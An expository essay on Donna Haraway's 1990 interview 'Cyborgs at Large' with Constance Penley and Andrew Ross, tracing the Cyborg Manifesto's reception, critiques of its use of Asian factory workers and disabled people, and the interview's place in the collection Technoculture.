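# Donna Haraway's interview "Cyborgs at Large" (1991)

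## What is the interview, and what was Haraway answering?

In "Cyborgs at Large," Constance Penley, a feminist film scholar, and Andrew Ross, a critic of popular culture, interview the American feminist theorist Donna Haraway about her best-known essay, "A Manifesto for Cyborgs" (1985). The interview appeared in the journal *Social Text* in 1990 (nos. 25–26, pages 8 to 23), according to the bibliography on the Feminist Theory Website's *Donna Haraway* page. In 1991 Penley and Ross put it at the front of *Technoculture*, their collection on technology and popular culture, followed by a short postscript by Haraway. The quotations from the interview below, and the account of what Haraway said in it, come from later scholars who quote it.

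Haraway came to feminist theory from biology. *Edges and Ecotones* (Haraway and Reti, 2007), an oral history of her years at the University of California, Santa Cruz, describes her zoology degree, with minors in philosophy and English, and her Yale doctorate under the ecologist G. Evelyn Hutchinson. She taught history of science at Johns Hopkins until a university committee refused her promotion because it did not consider her work history of science. Santa Cruz hired her the same month, for much the same reasons. From 1980 she held a post there in feminist theory, probably the first of its kind in the country, in an interdisciplinary graduate program called History of Consciousness. By the time of the interview she had published *Primate Visions* (1989), a large book on the scientists who study monkeys and apes.

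The Manifesto was then five years old and had been republished several times. The Feminist Theory Website lists an Australian reprint in 1987, a revised version and a Japanese translation in 1989, and two more American anthologies in 1990. Haraway revised the essay for her own 1991 collection, *Simians, Cyborgs, and Women*, under the title "A Cyborg Manifesto". Quotations from the Manifesto below use that version.

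### Five pages on socialist feminism

The essay began as a five-page assignment for *Socialist Review*, a journal of the American left. Haraway told Gane (2006), in *When We Have Never Been Human, What Is to Be Done?*, that shortly after Ronald Reagan's election the journal's West Coast collective asked her, the writer Barbara Ehrenreich and many others to write about what socialist feminism should do now that the right had won. Socialist feminism explains women's oppression through class and labor as well as gender. Haraway's answer ran to forty-four printed pages. She wanted to call it the "Cyborg Manifesto", as a joke on Marx's *Communist Manifesto*.

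Other invitations also contributed to the manifesto. In the interview *Cyborgs, Coyotes and Dogs* (Markussen, Olesen and Lykke, 2000), Haraway recalled that she began writing it in 1983, and that the West German socialist journal *Das Argument* had asked her for something on reproductive technologies. She also wrote a version for a left-wing conference in Yugoslavia but never delivered it. Instead, she and a small group of other participants demonstrated against the conference's division of labor, in which the women did the work while the men did the talking.

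Kafer (2013), in *Feminist, Queer, Crip*, a book on feminism and disability, traces the word "cyborg" to a 1960 article by Manfred Clynes and Nathan Kline, who proposed altering astronauts' bodies with drugs and implanted pumps so that they could live in space. Haraway did not know the article when she wrote *A Cyborg Manifesto* (Haraway, 1991), which defines a cyborg as "a hybrid of machine and organism" that belongs to social reality as well as to fiction. She says modern medicine and modern war are full of such couplings, and notes that the US military's command and intelligence systems cost $84 billion in 1984.

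She then says that by the late twentieth century "we are cyborgs", all of us. In the essay, the word describes how people already live with machines. It is also what Haraway calls a figure, an image to think with, here for people whose identities are mixed and partial and who have no original wholeness to go back to. She acknowledges that cyborgs are "the illegitimate offspring of militarism and patriarchal capitalism", but adds that illegitimate offspring are often unfaithful to their origins.

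### Three boundaries and a new form of power

The argument starts from three distinctions that Haraway thinks have broken down. One is between humans and animals, which people used to base on language, tool use, social behavior and mental life. She writes that none of these convincingly settles the matter any longer, and that many people no longer feel the need to settle it.

The line between organisms and machines has also broken down. Older machines did not move or design themselves, but late-twentieth-century machines make it hard to tell what develops by itself from what somebody designed. Haraway complains that "our machines are disturbingly lively, and we ourselves frighteningly inert". Microchips break down the boundary between the physical and the non-physical, since the newest machines are tiny, portable and nearly invisible, "nothing but signals". Haraway also mentions cruise missiles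 in this passage and calls the mobility of these machines "a matter of immense human pain in Detroit and Singapore", so she is less enthusiastic than she can sound.

Nobody can therefore appeal to nature as a settled basis for politics. This rules out the claim that biology fixes women's place, as well as a view held by many of Haraway's own allies, that technology means domination and resistance means a return to the organic body. Haraway wants readers to hold two views of a cyborg world at once, because she thinks either alone is misleading. In one, a grid of control covers the whole planet, and in the other, people live without fear of their kinship with animals and machines.

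Haraway calls the grid of control the "informatics of domination". She introduces it with a long chart that lists the old hierarchies on the left and their replacements on the right. Eugenics gives way to population control, reproduction to replication, mind to artificial intelligence, and, in the last row, white capitalist patriarchy to the informatics of domination itself. These replacements work by translating things into code. Communications engineers treat a telephone network or a weapons system as a problem of how much information flows, how fast and in which direction. Biologists had come to treat the organism similarly, as genetic code to be read. Once everything shares a common code, Haraway argues, any component can connect to any other, and those in charge can take things apart, reassemble them and exchange them. This kind of power works on rates and boundaries. A planner who wants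 to control births can use population targets and what each individual decision-maker stands to gain or lose, without mentioning the sacred duties of mothers.

The chart is schematic, and a reader could fairly ask how much of the old hierarchy disappeared. The essay's discussion of work is more concrete. Haraway borrows the phrase "homework economy" from Richard Gordon. It includes literal piecework at home, such as electronics assembly, but mostly it means that jobs in general are coming to resemble those employers used to give only to women. Haraway calls such work "feminized", whoever does it, because it is insecure, its hours extend past any fixed working day, and employers treat the people who do it as a reserve they can hire and dismiss as needed. White men in rich countries were losing unionized jobs and meeting these conditions for the first time, though she points out that Black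 women in the United States had long known them. She saw this as a practical basis for alliances across race and gender over basic life support, with or without jobs.

### Affinity, and the women in the example

Haraway disagrees with much of the feminism around her about what joins women in an alliance. She writes that nothing about being female "naturally binds women". Socialist feminists had looked for the bond in labor, extending the Marxist idea of work to include housework and motherhood. The legal theorist Catharine MacKinnon had looked for it in men's sexual appropriation of women. Haraway objects that each used one kind of domination to explain all the others and left no place for race in the structure of their theories. She includes herself among the socialist feminists who made this mistake.

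Her alternative is affinity, a relation of choice rather than blood. She takes the model from Chela Sandoval, a theorist who had studied how the political identity "women of color" came about. According to Sandoval, a Black woman or a Chicana in the United States found that "women" in practice meant white women, and that "black" or "Chicano" in practice meant men. Since no category fit them, these women deliberately built a common identity through coalition. Haraway also had an example from near where she lived. The Livermore Action Group, which campaigned to convert the weapons laboratories at Livermore, California, managed to keep witches, engineers, Christians, mothers and Leninists working together, and the affinity group in her own town was called Fission Impossible.

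Haraway combines these ideas in the sentence that later caused the trouble. She suggests that effective opposition might take its lead from the "constructed unities" of "unnatural cyborg women making chips in Asia and spiral dancing in Santa Rita jail". A footnote explains that police arrested anti-nuclear demonstrators in the early 1980s and held them in the Alameda County jail, where the spiral dance, a spiritual and political practice, linked the prisoners with their guards.

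Haraway does not explain why either group counts as cyborg, so Kafer infers the reasons. Kafer suggests that the factory workers qualify because they work in a global economy that ties their bodies to the machines they build, and the protesters because they practice coalition politics and oppose a technological order they cannot escape. On this reading, the two groups illustrate both halves of the essay, the homework economy and affinity politics.

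Haraway makes the purpose clearer in later pages, where she says that workers in the United States are supposed to regard the "offshore woman" as an enemy who threatens their security, and that she wants them to see a possible ally. She mentions young Korean women whom firms recruited from high school to assemble electronics, and Southeast Asian village women working in Japanese and American electronics firms, whom the anthropologist Aihwa Ong had described. She calls the village women "real-life cyborgs". The protesters had already chosen to form an alliance, but Haraway gives no example of the women who make the chips joining one with them, so the chip makers' part in this unity is something she hopes for.

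### The first readers

The quarrels over the essay began before it was published. *Socialist Review* had one collective on the East Coast and another in Berkeley. Haraway told Markussen and colleagues that the East Coast collective disapproved of the essay politically and did not want it in the journal. The Berkeley collective wanted it, and her editor there, the gay theorist and historian Jeff Escoffier, was enthusiastic.

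Kafer retells the episode from that interview and adds that the East Coast collective found the essay antifeminist, uncritical and naive about technology. Haraway says only that the collective disapproved and, separately, that "some" readers took the essay for anti-feminist techno-euphoria. The two groups may well have overlapped, but the only testimony here is Haraway's, from some fifteen years later, and she does not give the East Coast editors' reasons.

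Haraway said such readers had missed the irony. They took passages she wrote with "barely detained fury", as the printed interview has it, as her sincere position. She partly blamed herself. An ironist assumes that readers share her experiences and education, she said, and her own education was a privileged one that ran from biology to literary theory. She had found irony to be dangerous and not very kind. Misread irony does explain the charge of techno-euphoria, since the essay contains plenty of anger about missiles and sweatshops. It is a weaker answer to critics who saw that anger and objected to the theory.

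Elizabeth Weed reprinted the essay in her anthology *Coming to Terms* (1989), followed by responses from two of those critics. Mary Ann Doane drew on psychoanalytic theory, which explains how a person becomes a self through early separation and loss, above all the loss of an imagined unity with the mother. Haraway's cyborg has no origin story and so has never lost anything. Doane thought that an essay built on such a figure risked losing sight of how much loss matters in feminist theory. She also found no real theory of subjectivity in the essay to explain how anyone comes to be a person with desires and an inner life, and thought Haraway was too caught up in her utopian myth.

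Haraway meant to keep psychoanalysis out. She told Markussen and colleagues that it dominated fields such as film theory and did not seem right to her for analyzing science and technology. But she said that the cyborg did have an unconscious, though not a Freudian one. Her reply answers the suspicion that she had forgotten the question, but it does not supply the theory that Doane found missing. Doane's criticism seems to identify the problem behind readers' complaints of too much utopianism.

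Joan Scott, a historian, called her response "Cyborgian Socialists?", and the question mark was aimed at the socialism. She saw in the essay traces of an older kind of analysis that Haraway had not entirely displaced, in particular an implicit determinism, the assumption that the economy or technology drives everything else. (She also thought that Haraway romanticized women of color.)

Haraway could point to her text to defend herself against the charge of determinism. She uses the phrase "the social relations of science and technology" to say that people's relations with one another shape what machines do, and she says that new technologies made the homework economy possible but did not cause it. But Scott had a point. In the 1991 version, Haraway still matches three stages of capitalism with three forms of the family, and still calls the fusion of people with machines "made inevitable by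 the social relations of science and technology". This makes social relations the cause instead of technology alone, but it still treats the result as inevitable.

Rebecca Pohl, who wrote a guide to the Manifesto, recommends the interview with Penley and Ross as a record of how Haraway responded to these early criticisms. Pohl finds her open to revising parts of the essay but determined to keep some of its premises. Kafer reports that the interviewers questioned, among other things, Haraway's choice of the chip makers as an example.

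## What did Haraway take back about who counts as a cyborg?

Haraway accepted much of the interviewers' criticism. Kafer quotes her agreeing that her "narrative partly ends up further imperializing, say, the Malaysian factory worker". Imperializing is Haraway's word for imposing one's own image of identity on people in very different positions. She said that if she rewrote the Manifesto, she would be much more cautious about calling other people cyborgs. She also wished for "a family of figures", a range of creatures that cross boundaries, because she hoped several images would be less imperializing than one.

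The retraction is limited. Haraway said "partly", and Kafer reports no retreat from the essay's account of global production or from its case for alliances based on affinity. *In Search of My Robot* (Rhee, 2016), an essay on race and robots, describes a larger change. Rhee writes that Haraway has since revised her position on treating the protesters and the Asian workers as one "we", equally close to the cyborg. Rhee cites page 17 of the *Social Text* printing, probably the same passage that Kafer cites from pages 12 and 13 of *Technoculture*. The words Kafer quotes support a narrower reading, in which Haraway regrets having spoken for the workers but does not settle whether "cyborg" fits them.

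Haraway had seen the danger earlier. The 1991 version of the Manifesto still includes the sentence about the chip makers, but a page later she asks "who counts as 'us' in my own rhetoric". That version came out a year after the interview first appeared, though she may have finished revising it before then, since a revised text had already appeared in 1989.

The criticism must have been uncomfortable, because race was one of her reasons for inventing the figure. Shortly before the exchange about the factory worker, Haraway says that the lack of a "compelling account of race and sex at the same time" helped prompt the cyborg (p. 11, quoted in Bastian 2006, *Haraway’s Lost Cyborg and the Possibilities of Transversalism*). She had found this omission in feminist theory and wanted a figure that would not repeat it.

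Race may not be quite the right word for what went wrong with the chip makers, though. In the interview *Prospects for a Materialist Informatics*, Haraway later told Nakamura (2003), a scholar of race and the internet, that "race", as North Americans use it, is not always the best way to approach the situation of information workers in Southeast Asia. Their class and their countries' positions in international trade matter too.

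### One name for two groups of women

The two halves of Haraway's sentence describe women in very different positions. The American woman in Santa Rita jail had chosen to protest and risk arrest. Her country's companies profited from cheap assembly abroad, which let her buy electronics for less. The Malaysian woman making chips earned a wage from the same system, and her family may have depended on it. She also bore burdens that the protester did not, since, as Kafer notes, companies could save on labor and safety by producing where she lived. If a campaign against one of these companies closed a plant, the Malaysian woman would lose her job, while the American might pay more for a radio.

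The literary scholar Malini Johar Schueller made this objection in a 2005 article that Kafer quotes. Schueller thinks an alliance between the two groups could be "energizing and powerful", but that anyone who proposes it has to acknowledge that the demonstrators benefit from globalization, "in however weak a fashion", and that the workers have different interests. Women who need to feed their families "might not always join the protestors against multinationals". Schueller complains that Haraway joins the two groups with an "and" that she does not theorize.

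An alliance could still work, since both women might want safer chemicals in the plant, say, or recognition for a union. To find such a shared demand, organizers would have to ask what each woman needs and what she can risk, and calling them both cyborgs does not help with that. Haraway could have drawn the distinction, because she writes at length elsewhere in the essay about insecure work and who does it. Carol Stabile, another critic whom Kafer cites, doubts that the cyborg can deal with class at all, given "the increasingly insurmountable walls that divide classes". That seems too strong for an essay with so much about jobs, but it is a fair complaint about the sentence on the chip makers.

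The sentence is also less specific about the women assembling chips than about the spiral dancers, placing the dancers in a single California jail and the chip workers only in "Asia". Kafer points out that Haraway explains the spiral dance in a note but treats it as obvious why assembling chips makes someone a cyborg. Even in the later passage on village women, Kafer finds Haraway more specific about the production line than about the women.

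Haraway had taken part in feminist anti-nuclear activism, so when she called the protesters cyborgs, she was describing people much like herself. But she was an outsider when she applied the name to the factory workers, and they had no say in it.

The cover of Haraway's 1991 collection, *Simians, Cyborgs, and Women*, raises the same problem. It reproduces a painting by Lynn Randolph, who said she kept thinking about Haraway's description of badly paid Asian women with "nimble fingers." Randolph painted a Chinese woman in a tiger headdress, with a computer board on her chest and her hands at a giant keyboard among the stars. Randolph wrote, "She can do anything." Rhee welcomes the picture as showing the Asian worker using technology for her own purposes.

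But the model did not work in a factory. Randolph identifies her as Grace Li, who studied sociology under Randolph's late husband at the University of Houston. Haraway gave Nakamura a different account: the model came from Beijing and was Randolph's colleague at the Radcliffe Institute in Massachusetts around the time of the Tiananmen Square protests. Haraway gave these details to show that the painting depicts a particular person and not "a woman of color in some universalist sense".

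Before the interview, Joan Scott had objected to Haraway's expectations about these women's politics. Kafer quotes Scott asking how Haraway's hopes for them differ from "the romantic attribution by white liberal or socialist women" of the right politics to minority or working-class women. For example, a woman who makes chips might want overtime or a supervisor's job and have no interest in opposing the company. She would disappoint a theorist who had presented her as a guide to effective opposition.

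Scott's complaint would still apply even if Haraway had answered Schueller's, because a writer can describe a woman's wages and employer accurately and still expect her to rescue socialism. It would also apply if Haraway stopped using the word "cyborg", since the white women Scott had in mind had been idealizing other women long before anyone called those women cyborgs. Haraway's promise to be cautious partly answers the complaint, but being cautious about a word is easier than being cautious about one's political hopes. According to Kafer, Scott still found the essay compelling, unlike Schueller.

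### Coalition without sameness

Haraway's best defense is that she never meant the women in her example to be the same. She followed Chela Sandoval's model of alliance, which involves a political skill Sandoval called "oppositional consciousness". Haraway explains in the Manifesto that "those refused stable membership in the social categories of race, sex, or class" learn to read how power works. They can then act together without first proving that they have the same experience or nature.

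Bastian argues that readers took up the cyborg's machine parts and largely ignored its theory of coalition, which Haraway drew from Sandoval and other feminists of color, including Gloria Anzaldúa and Trinh T. Minh-ha. Bastian sees a clear basis for Haraway's figures in Anzaldúa's writing about the *mestiza*, a woman who lives on the borders between familiar and foreign identities and learns to use her position tactically. A group built on such ideas can focus on particular goals without having to show that its members are innocent or alike.

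Bastian adds that Haraway aimed her argument mainly at people who were not themselves severely oppressed. Haraway used the cyborg to ask white feminists to give up the secure identity of "woman". On this reading, the protester in the jail has more to change than the chip maker. The reading is attractive and fits Haraway's remark about race and sex, but a reader would not guess it from the sentence itself, which gives both women the same role.

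Bastian is also concerned that Haraway prefers the positive side of not fitting a category and says little about the anger and fear that go with it. Women such as Sandoval and Anzaldúa described a way of thinking that people had developed under brutal conditions because they fit no category. Haraway's preference may explain why she offered the chip maker as a hopeful example without asking what that woman would have to endure to hope.

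Kafer reports that Sandoval saw a resemblance between the cyborg's view of connection and Indigenous writing in which people form tribes or lineages through affinity instead of blood. Sandoval objected that too many cyborg theorists credited Haraway alone with the idea of affinity through difference. Haraway told Nakamura that she saw among her readers "a kind of motivated refusal to acknowledge the racial analysis" in her work. She said that some allies on the left still thought she had sold out and that some enthusiasts did not want to hear about suffering.

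This is a reasonable answer to people who took the cyborg for a gadget. It does not answer Schueller, or the philosopher Mariana Ortega, whose objections start from the passages on race. Kafer summarizes their shared complaint. Haraway says that women of color achieved their common identity through political struggle, but she then treats their writing as if it were all alike. She is too quick, they argue, to assume that all Chicanas feel the same way about La Malinche, the Indigenous woman who interpreted for the conquistador Hernán Cortés. Schueller also notices that Haraway discusses women of color and feminist science fiction as separate groups of texts, and puts Octavia Butler, a Black novelist, with the science fiction. (Haraway does call the groups overlapping.)

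Schueller criticizes the broader use of analogy to bring race into feminist theory. Haraway suggests that "women of color" might be a cyborg identity because it fuses several outsider positions into something new. *The Gendered Cyborg*, an online essay about the sculptors Lee Bul and Fan Xiaoyan, reports Schueller's reply that the comparison disregards each woman's situation and turns women of color into one uniform group. The analogy picks out a feature that many women share, so it is little help in understanding how a Chicana writer's life differs from a Malaysian factory worker's.

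The same essay also questions whether cyborg theory suits the two East Asian sculptors, partly because neither meant her sculptures to be read through it. It cites Julia DeCook, who argued in 2021 that the idea of the cyborg comes from a Western philosophy of selfhood and technology. If DeCook is right, Haraway could not repair the Manifesto by choosing her examples more carefully. Haraway made a narrower concession to Penley and Ross. She worried about the effect of one figure on other people and wanted to put more figures beside it.

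Sandoval's work supports Haraway's general idea of alliance but counts against the example of factory workers in another country as cyborgs. The Manifesto describes "women of color" as "a name contested at its origins by those whom it would incorporate". These women argued about the name, and some of them took it up. Haraway also admired Sandoval for a kind of solidarity that works, in words Bastian quotes, "without relying on a logic of appropriation, incorporation, and taxonomic identification". Calling the factory workers cyborgs, with no sign that they wanted the name, looks a good deal like taxonomic identification.

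More than a decade after the interview with Penley and Ross first appeared, Haraway still included workers in her idea of the cyborg. Nakamura suggested to her that people who work in chip factories or empty the garbage cans in Silicon Valley are just as much cyborgs as programmers. "Exactly," Haraway replied. She said she had wanted the cyborg to stand for a whole world that included designers and users, but also makers, cleaners and people who refuse the technology. The question to ask, she said, is "Who is where in these worlds".

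Haraway also warned that "women of color" can become a misleading universal category as quickly as "man" or "woman" if it makes people think that one way of talking about race applies everywhere. The interview came two years before Schueller's article and partly answers Schueller's point. If "cyborg" refers to the system, the chip maker and the programmer can both belong to it without having the same interests. The differences between them then become the thing to study, though the workers still have no part in choosing the word.

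### Disabled people as ready-made examples

Kafer found that Haraway had also written about disabled people as cyborgs from an outsider's perspective. Late in the Manifesto, Haraway writes that "paraplegics and other severely handicapped people" perhaps have "the most intense experiences of complex hybridization", meaning the joining of body and machine. She does not describe any of these experiences. Her one example comes from fiction, Anne McCaffrey's *The Ship Who Sang*, in which a severely disabled child can survive only if her brain is removed from her body and put into a spaceship.

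Haraway's phrase "severely handicapped" struck Kafer as odd. "Handicapped" was still common in 1985, but in a footnote to the same sentence Haraway writes "disabled/differently abled" and remarks that social definitions of ability depend on context. Kafer suspects that Haraway used "severely handicapped" twice in the main text because she needed readers to picture a person wholly dependent on machines.

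The structure of the essay is better evidence. Haraway mentions disabled people between her discussions of writing by women of color and of feminist science fiction. They belong to neither discussion, and she leaves them out when she turns to political alliances. She treats the factory worker somewhat better, since she writes about the worker's employers and hopes American workers will see the worker as an ally. She mentions disabled people only to show that bodies need not end at the skin.

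Kafer lists what such a treatment leaves out. A brace that makes walking easier can also damage the skin. A prosthetic hand that a British technology site called "cyborg-style" cost $18,000 at a time when most disabled Americans had no job (only 16.8 percent were employed in 2009). These figures are from long after the Manifesto, and Kafer cites the hand's cost to criticize journalists who celebrated the technology. But Haraway could have asked in 1985 who paid for wheelchairs and whether braces hurt, and she was already asking similar questions about electronics workers.

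None of this was part of the concession. Kafer counts Penley and Ross among the many critics, from Scott to Schueller, who challenged Haraway's use of the factory workers and did not question her use of disabled people. Kafer's explanation is that feminist theorists had learned to notice when a Western writer turned women in poorer countries into illustrations, but still thought of disability as a plain medical fact with no politics in it. This is plausible, though some of these critics may just have been writing about something else. Haraway's promise to be more careful about calling other people cyborgs ought to cover disabled people as well. She made it in answer to a question about factory workers, and it was left to Kafer to extend it. (Kafer is wary of claiming that disability works "like race" in the essay, and sets the two criticisms side by side without treating them as one.)

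The anthropologist Steven Kurzman, whom Kafer quotes, describes his artificial leg very differently. His health insurer paid the $11,000 it cost, but he had to get a job to have the insurance. The leg's materials and design came from military technology, and the man who built it was struggling to keep a small business going as larger companies took over the field. "I am not a cyborg simply because I wear an artificial limb," Kurzman writes. He thinks that if the word applies to him at all, it describes his place among the people and companies that make, sell and pay for the leg. Haraway's factory workers seem to qualify as cyborgs for a similar reason, so she could have used the essay's economic analysis to include disabled people.

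Kafer wants to keep the cyborg but base it on what people do politically. One of her examples is Laura Hershey, whom the Muscular Dystrophy Association used as a poster child in 1973 and 1974 to raise money for a cure. Hershey later helped lead the campaign against the association's annual telethon, and she depended on a power wheelchair and a ventilator to do that work. In Kafer's view, Hershey "becomes a cyborg" through her activism and alliances, not because of the equipment.

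That is a better reason for the name, but a theorist is still choosing it for someone else. Kafer admits that Hershey would be very unlikely to call herself a cyborg. She also says she isn't claiming that such activists are "real" cyborgs, and that people can describe their politics well without the word.

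## How does the interview fit its editors' view of technology and popular culture?

Penley and Ross put the interview at the front of *Technoculture*, a book with its own argument about technology. They explained that argument to Moore in *Constance Penley and Andrew Ross, Editors of Technoculture*, two telephone interviews for the magazine *Mondo 2000*. The text is undated, but Ross mentions the Earth Summit in Rio "this summer", which dates it to 1992. The Tonearm (2024) describes *Mondo* as a cyberpunk magazine that covered virtual reality, smart drugs and transhumanism, the hope that technology will let people outgrow human limits.

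Ross said that he and Penley were "tired of hearing, especially from the left, that technology is hard domination", meaning that it simply gives the powerful control over everyone else. He accepted that this view was partly true, but he thought that people who heard nothing else would feel helpless, which suited those already in power. For example, an office worker who believes that her employer's computer records everything she does has little reason to look for what it doesn't record.

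Ross disliked *Mondo*'s story too. He told the magazine's own interviewer that its promise of limitless possibilities for the species would probably benefit a small minority, and that he wanted his and Penley's *Technoculture* (1991) to avoid its "open celebratory tone". He imagined that most people's stories were "somewhat in between". In its description of the book, the publisher rejects the same two extremes, technology as a "satanic mill of domination" and as something sublime.

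Penley was fonder of *Mondo*. "I like projects that go too far," she said. When Moore asked whether the magazine achieved some of what Haraway wanted, Penley agreed, but she pointed out that *Technoculture* considers its groups case by case and said, "Just because it's different doesn't mean it's better."

Haraway's position is close to the editors', but the Manifesto asks readers to hold both extremes in mind at once, whereas Ross looks for the truth between them. She was also more interested in where machines come from. Ross would want to know what the office worker can do with her computer, and Haraway would also want to know who had assembled it. Joseph Dumit, who reviewed the book while at Haraway's graduate program in Santa Cruz, reports that in lectures in 1991 she described technology as "frozen labor". Dumit, in *Technoculture*, explains that this means asking who made an object,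 who transported and sold it, and who will dispose of it.

### Robot women and the Challenger crew

Penley's examples come mostly from film and television. She taught a course on science fiction film, and she told Moore that such films had projected anxiety about technology onto women's bodies from the beginning. Her main example was *Metropolis* (1927), in which a mad scientist called Rotwang creates the robot Maria (Smelik, 2015, *Cinematic fantasies of becoming cyborg*). The robot is the double of a woman whom the workers trust, and it incites them to wreck the machines that keep their city dry. The city's ruler ordered the deception, but the crowd burns the robot as a witch. Penley thought that fears of technology and women getting out of control had merged at a time when both were gaining power.

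"Projection" is a psychoanalytic idea, and Csicsery-Ronay (1992), in *Postmodern Technoculture, or The Gordian Knot Revisited*, mentions Penley's particular interest in psychoanalysis. Haraway had deliberately kept psychoanalysis out of the Manifesto. She also uses the woman-machine differently from Penley, who explains why men found it frightening. Haraway ends the Manifesto by saying that she would rather be a cyborg than a goddess.

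Penley's other main example was NASA, which she said had "modelled itself on Star Trek". She said that scientists learn more from unmanned flights, so the agency needed another way to win support for sending people into space. It named the first shuttle *Enterprise* and hired Nichelle Nichols, who had played Lieutenant Uhura, to recruit women and minorities as astronauts. Penley added that the crew of the shuttle *Challenger*, mixed in race and sex, was a kind of *Star Trek* crew. That is her inference, and such a recruiting drive would tend to produce mixed crews anyway.

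The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in 1986, killing everyone aboard, including a schoolteacher, Christa McAuliffe. Penley collected the jokes that children told afterwards. In the first one she heard, McAuliffe's last words were a question about what a button did, although no button caused the disaster. The joke fits Penley's account of *Metropolis* rather well, since it blames a woman for the failure of a machine that other people built.

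Ross wanted to expand the definition of technology to include social and cultural practices, and the early astronaut program shows why. Penley told Moore that women had outperformed men on every criterion in tests in the 1960s. Moore had not managed to check the magazine article she cited, but telephoned a NASA doctor, who said that women were kept out because President Eisenhower had required training at a test-pilot school whose admissions rule excluded them.

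### Fans, activists and hackers

The chapters of *Technoculture* describe what particular groups did with the technology around them. Penley's chapter is about slash fans, women who write stories in which Captain Kirk and Mr. Spock of *Star Trek* are lovers. The name comes from the slash in "Kirk/Spock". Dumit describes how these women used photocopiers, mailing lists and video recorders to make and distribute their own magazines and re-edited videos. The producers had meant people to watch the series, and this community of fans also used it as material for their own writing.

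Paula Treichler's chapter is about ACT UP, the AIDS activist organization whose members taught themselves the science of drug trials and the workings of the federal agency that approves medicines. They used civil disobedience and the press to demand faster access to treatment. Penley wanted such chapters to give "a sense of agency" without celebrating the movements for their own sake.

Ross wrote about hackers, people who use computer systems inventively and often illegally. He proposed extending the term to employees who slow down on the job or sabotage the systems that monitor them. Csicsery-Ronay suspected that this stretched a term that had a fairly clear meaning, and complained of an "ich bin ein Hacker" attitude that blurred the line between the critic and the people he studied. Branwyn, who reviewed the book as a member of the subculture, mostly admired the chapter but noticed Ross's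 "armchair knowledge" of hackers.

Ross's use of "hacker" for a typist who works slowly on purpose raises a problem like the one he and Penley had raised with Haraway. The typist may be no more likely to call herself a hacker than a Malaysian chip maker is to call herself a cyborg. Ross's usage is easier to defend, because the typist has at least resisted something, while Haraway's chip maker counted as a cyborg because of her job.

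The chip maker also fits awkwardly into the book. Dumit quotes the editors' introduction, where they say that the essays deal almost exclusively with technoculture "in Western society", where the new technologies "have penetrated deepest". He reports that the interview returns to whether critics should still call Malaysian factory workers cyborgs, but that much of the book then turns to American high-tech popular culture. He mentions no chapter about the people who made the slash fans' video recorders. Dumit was a member of Haraway's program and may have favored her questions over the editors', but the book does have the gap he describes.

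Dumit also disliked how contributors recommended a "middle path" between fear and love of technology. He thought they too often dismissed both feelings as errors, when people's hostility to nuclear power or automation might be a sensible response to a threat to their way of life. Ross's argument about helplessness is weaker here, because a worker whose employer is about to automate her job can feel helpless without hearing a story from the left.

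The book may also lean towards optimism. Csicsery-Ronay counted only two essays that found almost nothing redeeming in the subculture they studied. Penley and Ross chose mostly groups that were fighting back, so their cases could show that resistance was possible but not how common it was. Csicsery-Ronay also asked whether critics, perhaps afraid of looking like Luddites, had accepted the cyborg too early, when the concept was still so indefinite that it amounted to a utopia.

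Nettime's *Building a Progressive, Pragmatic Futurism* also warns that consumer capitalism quickly takes over symbolic gestures of resistance and sells them. The novelist William Gibson had written that the street finds its own uses for things, and the essay replies that "the strip mall finds its own uses for things, too". The danger is real for slash fiction, which works mainly through symbols, but smaller for ACT UP, because its members wanted medicines and could tell whether they had got them.

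### The armored cyborg and the permeable one

In 1991 most people knew the cyborg from films, where machinery usually makes a body harder to hurt. Tucker traces the powered suits in films such as *Elysium* to the "hard bodies" of the 1980s, the white, heavily muscled American men who were the heroes of the Rambo films. Haraway's hybrid, by contrast, is permeable. It depends on what it connects with and can be changed by it, much as the witches and engineers at Livermore had to tolerate one another to run a campaign. The two images have a common origin. In *The Cyborg and the Kitchen Sink*, Csicsery-Ronay (1998) observes that Haraway had found her own uses for "one of the hardest science-fictional and military chimeras".

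By 2000 the political theorist Judith Squires thought the armored cyborg was winning a cultural battle. Bastian quotes her view that cyborgs as "techno-fascist celebrations of invulnerability", a phrase Squires was herself quoting, were beating Haraway's "semi-permeable hybrid cyborgs". As a claim about popularity this is hard to dispute, since *Terminator 2*, released the same year as *Technoculture*, reached a larger audience than any feminist theorist could expect.

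Bastian was more troubled by some scholars' readings of that film. William Macauley and Angel Gordo-López had argued in 1995 that its villain, the T-1000, was politically transgressive, and Bastian wondered whether Haraway's cyborg had been lost altogether. The T-1000 does cross many boundaries, since it is a killer made of liquid metal that can pass for a policeman, a mother or a patch of floor. But its bullet holes close within seconds, and it copies people without needing anything from them. It has no living parts, so it does not even meet Haraway's definition of a cyborg. It is different from humans, but Penley's warning about difference applies to it.

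Haraway made a similar complaint in 2000, quoted by Bastian, that people had reduced the cyborg to "technophilic euphoria or glitzy love of all things cyber". Fernandez, in *Whatever Happened to the Cyborg Manifesto?*, writes that artificial limbs once thought monstrous had become beautiful, and that the cyborg as an image of "edgy radicalism" belonged to the electronics and fashion industries. She also blames feminists who wrote about the internet for stressing the "cyber" and playing down the feminism.

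### Chatbots, deepfakes and the courts

Recent writers have tested Haraway's ideas against newer technology, though the first two discussed here assess the Manifesto and not the interview. In *Donna Haraway's Utopian Promise*, published in The Yale Review, O'Gieblyn (2026) credits Haraway with foreseeing insecure work that moves in and out of the home and is hard to organize. Contractors in poorer countries, for example, now label training data for AI companies for two dollars an hour and have little contact with one another. But O'Gieblyn objects that Haraway "offered few concrete suggestions" for using technology for feminist ends, in the Manifesto or afterwards.

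Other chapters of *Technoculture* partly make up for this with concrete suggestions. The collective behind *Processed World*, a magazine by discontented office workers, explains how it organized, published and got its message to people on the street, and DeeDee Halleck describes how local groups made their own programs for public-access television. But these suggestions suited machines that a small group could buy and run. O'Gieblyn points out that today's systems are proprietary and so opaque that their own makers struggle to interpret them. A fan could re-edit *Star Trek* on her own video recorder, but she has much less control over a chatbot that a company runs and can alter.

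O'Gieblyn also argues that generative AI has made the boundary between human and machine "practically invisible", so that nobody can playfully cross it. This is a fair description for readers of the finished text, since reviewers of academic papers often cannot tell which prose a machine wrote. It fits the production of the system less well, because the worker who labels data for two dollars an hour is easy to distinguish from the model, as is the company that profits from both. Asking Haraway's question about frozen labor would make that boundary visible again.

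Nearly all pornographic deepfakes target women, and feminists have campaigned for laws that keep real and fabricated images apart. O'Gieblyn thinks these campaigns seem to go against Haraway's hopes for technology. But Haraway pairs "pleasure in the confusion of boundaries" with responsibility for how people draw them, and a law against faking someone's body without her consent fits that responsibility well.

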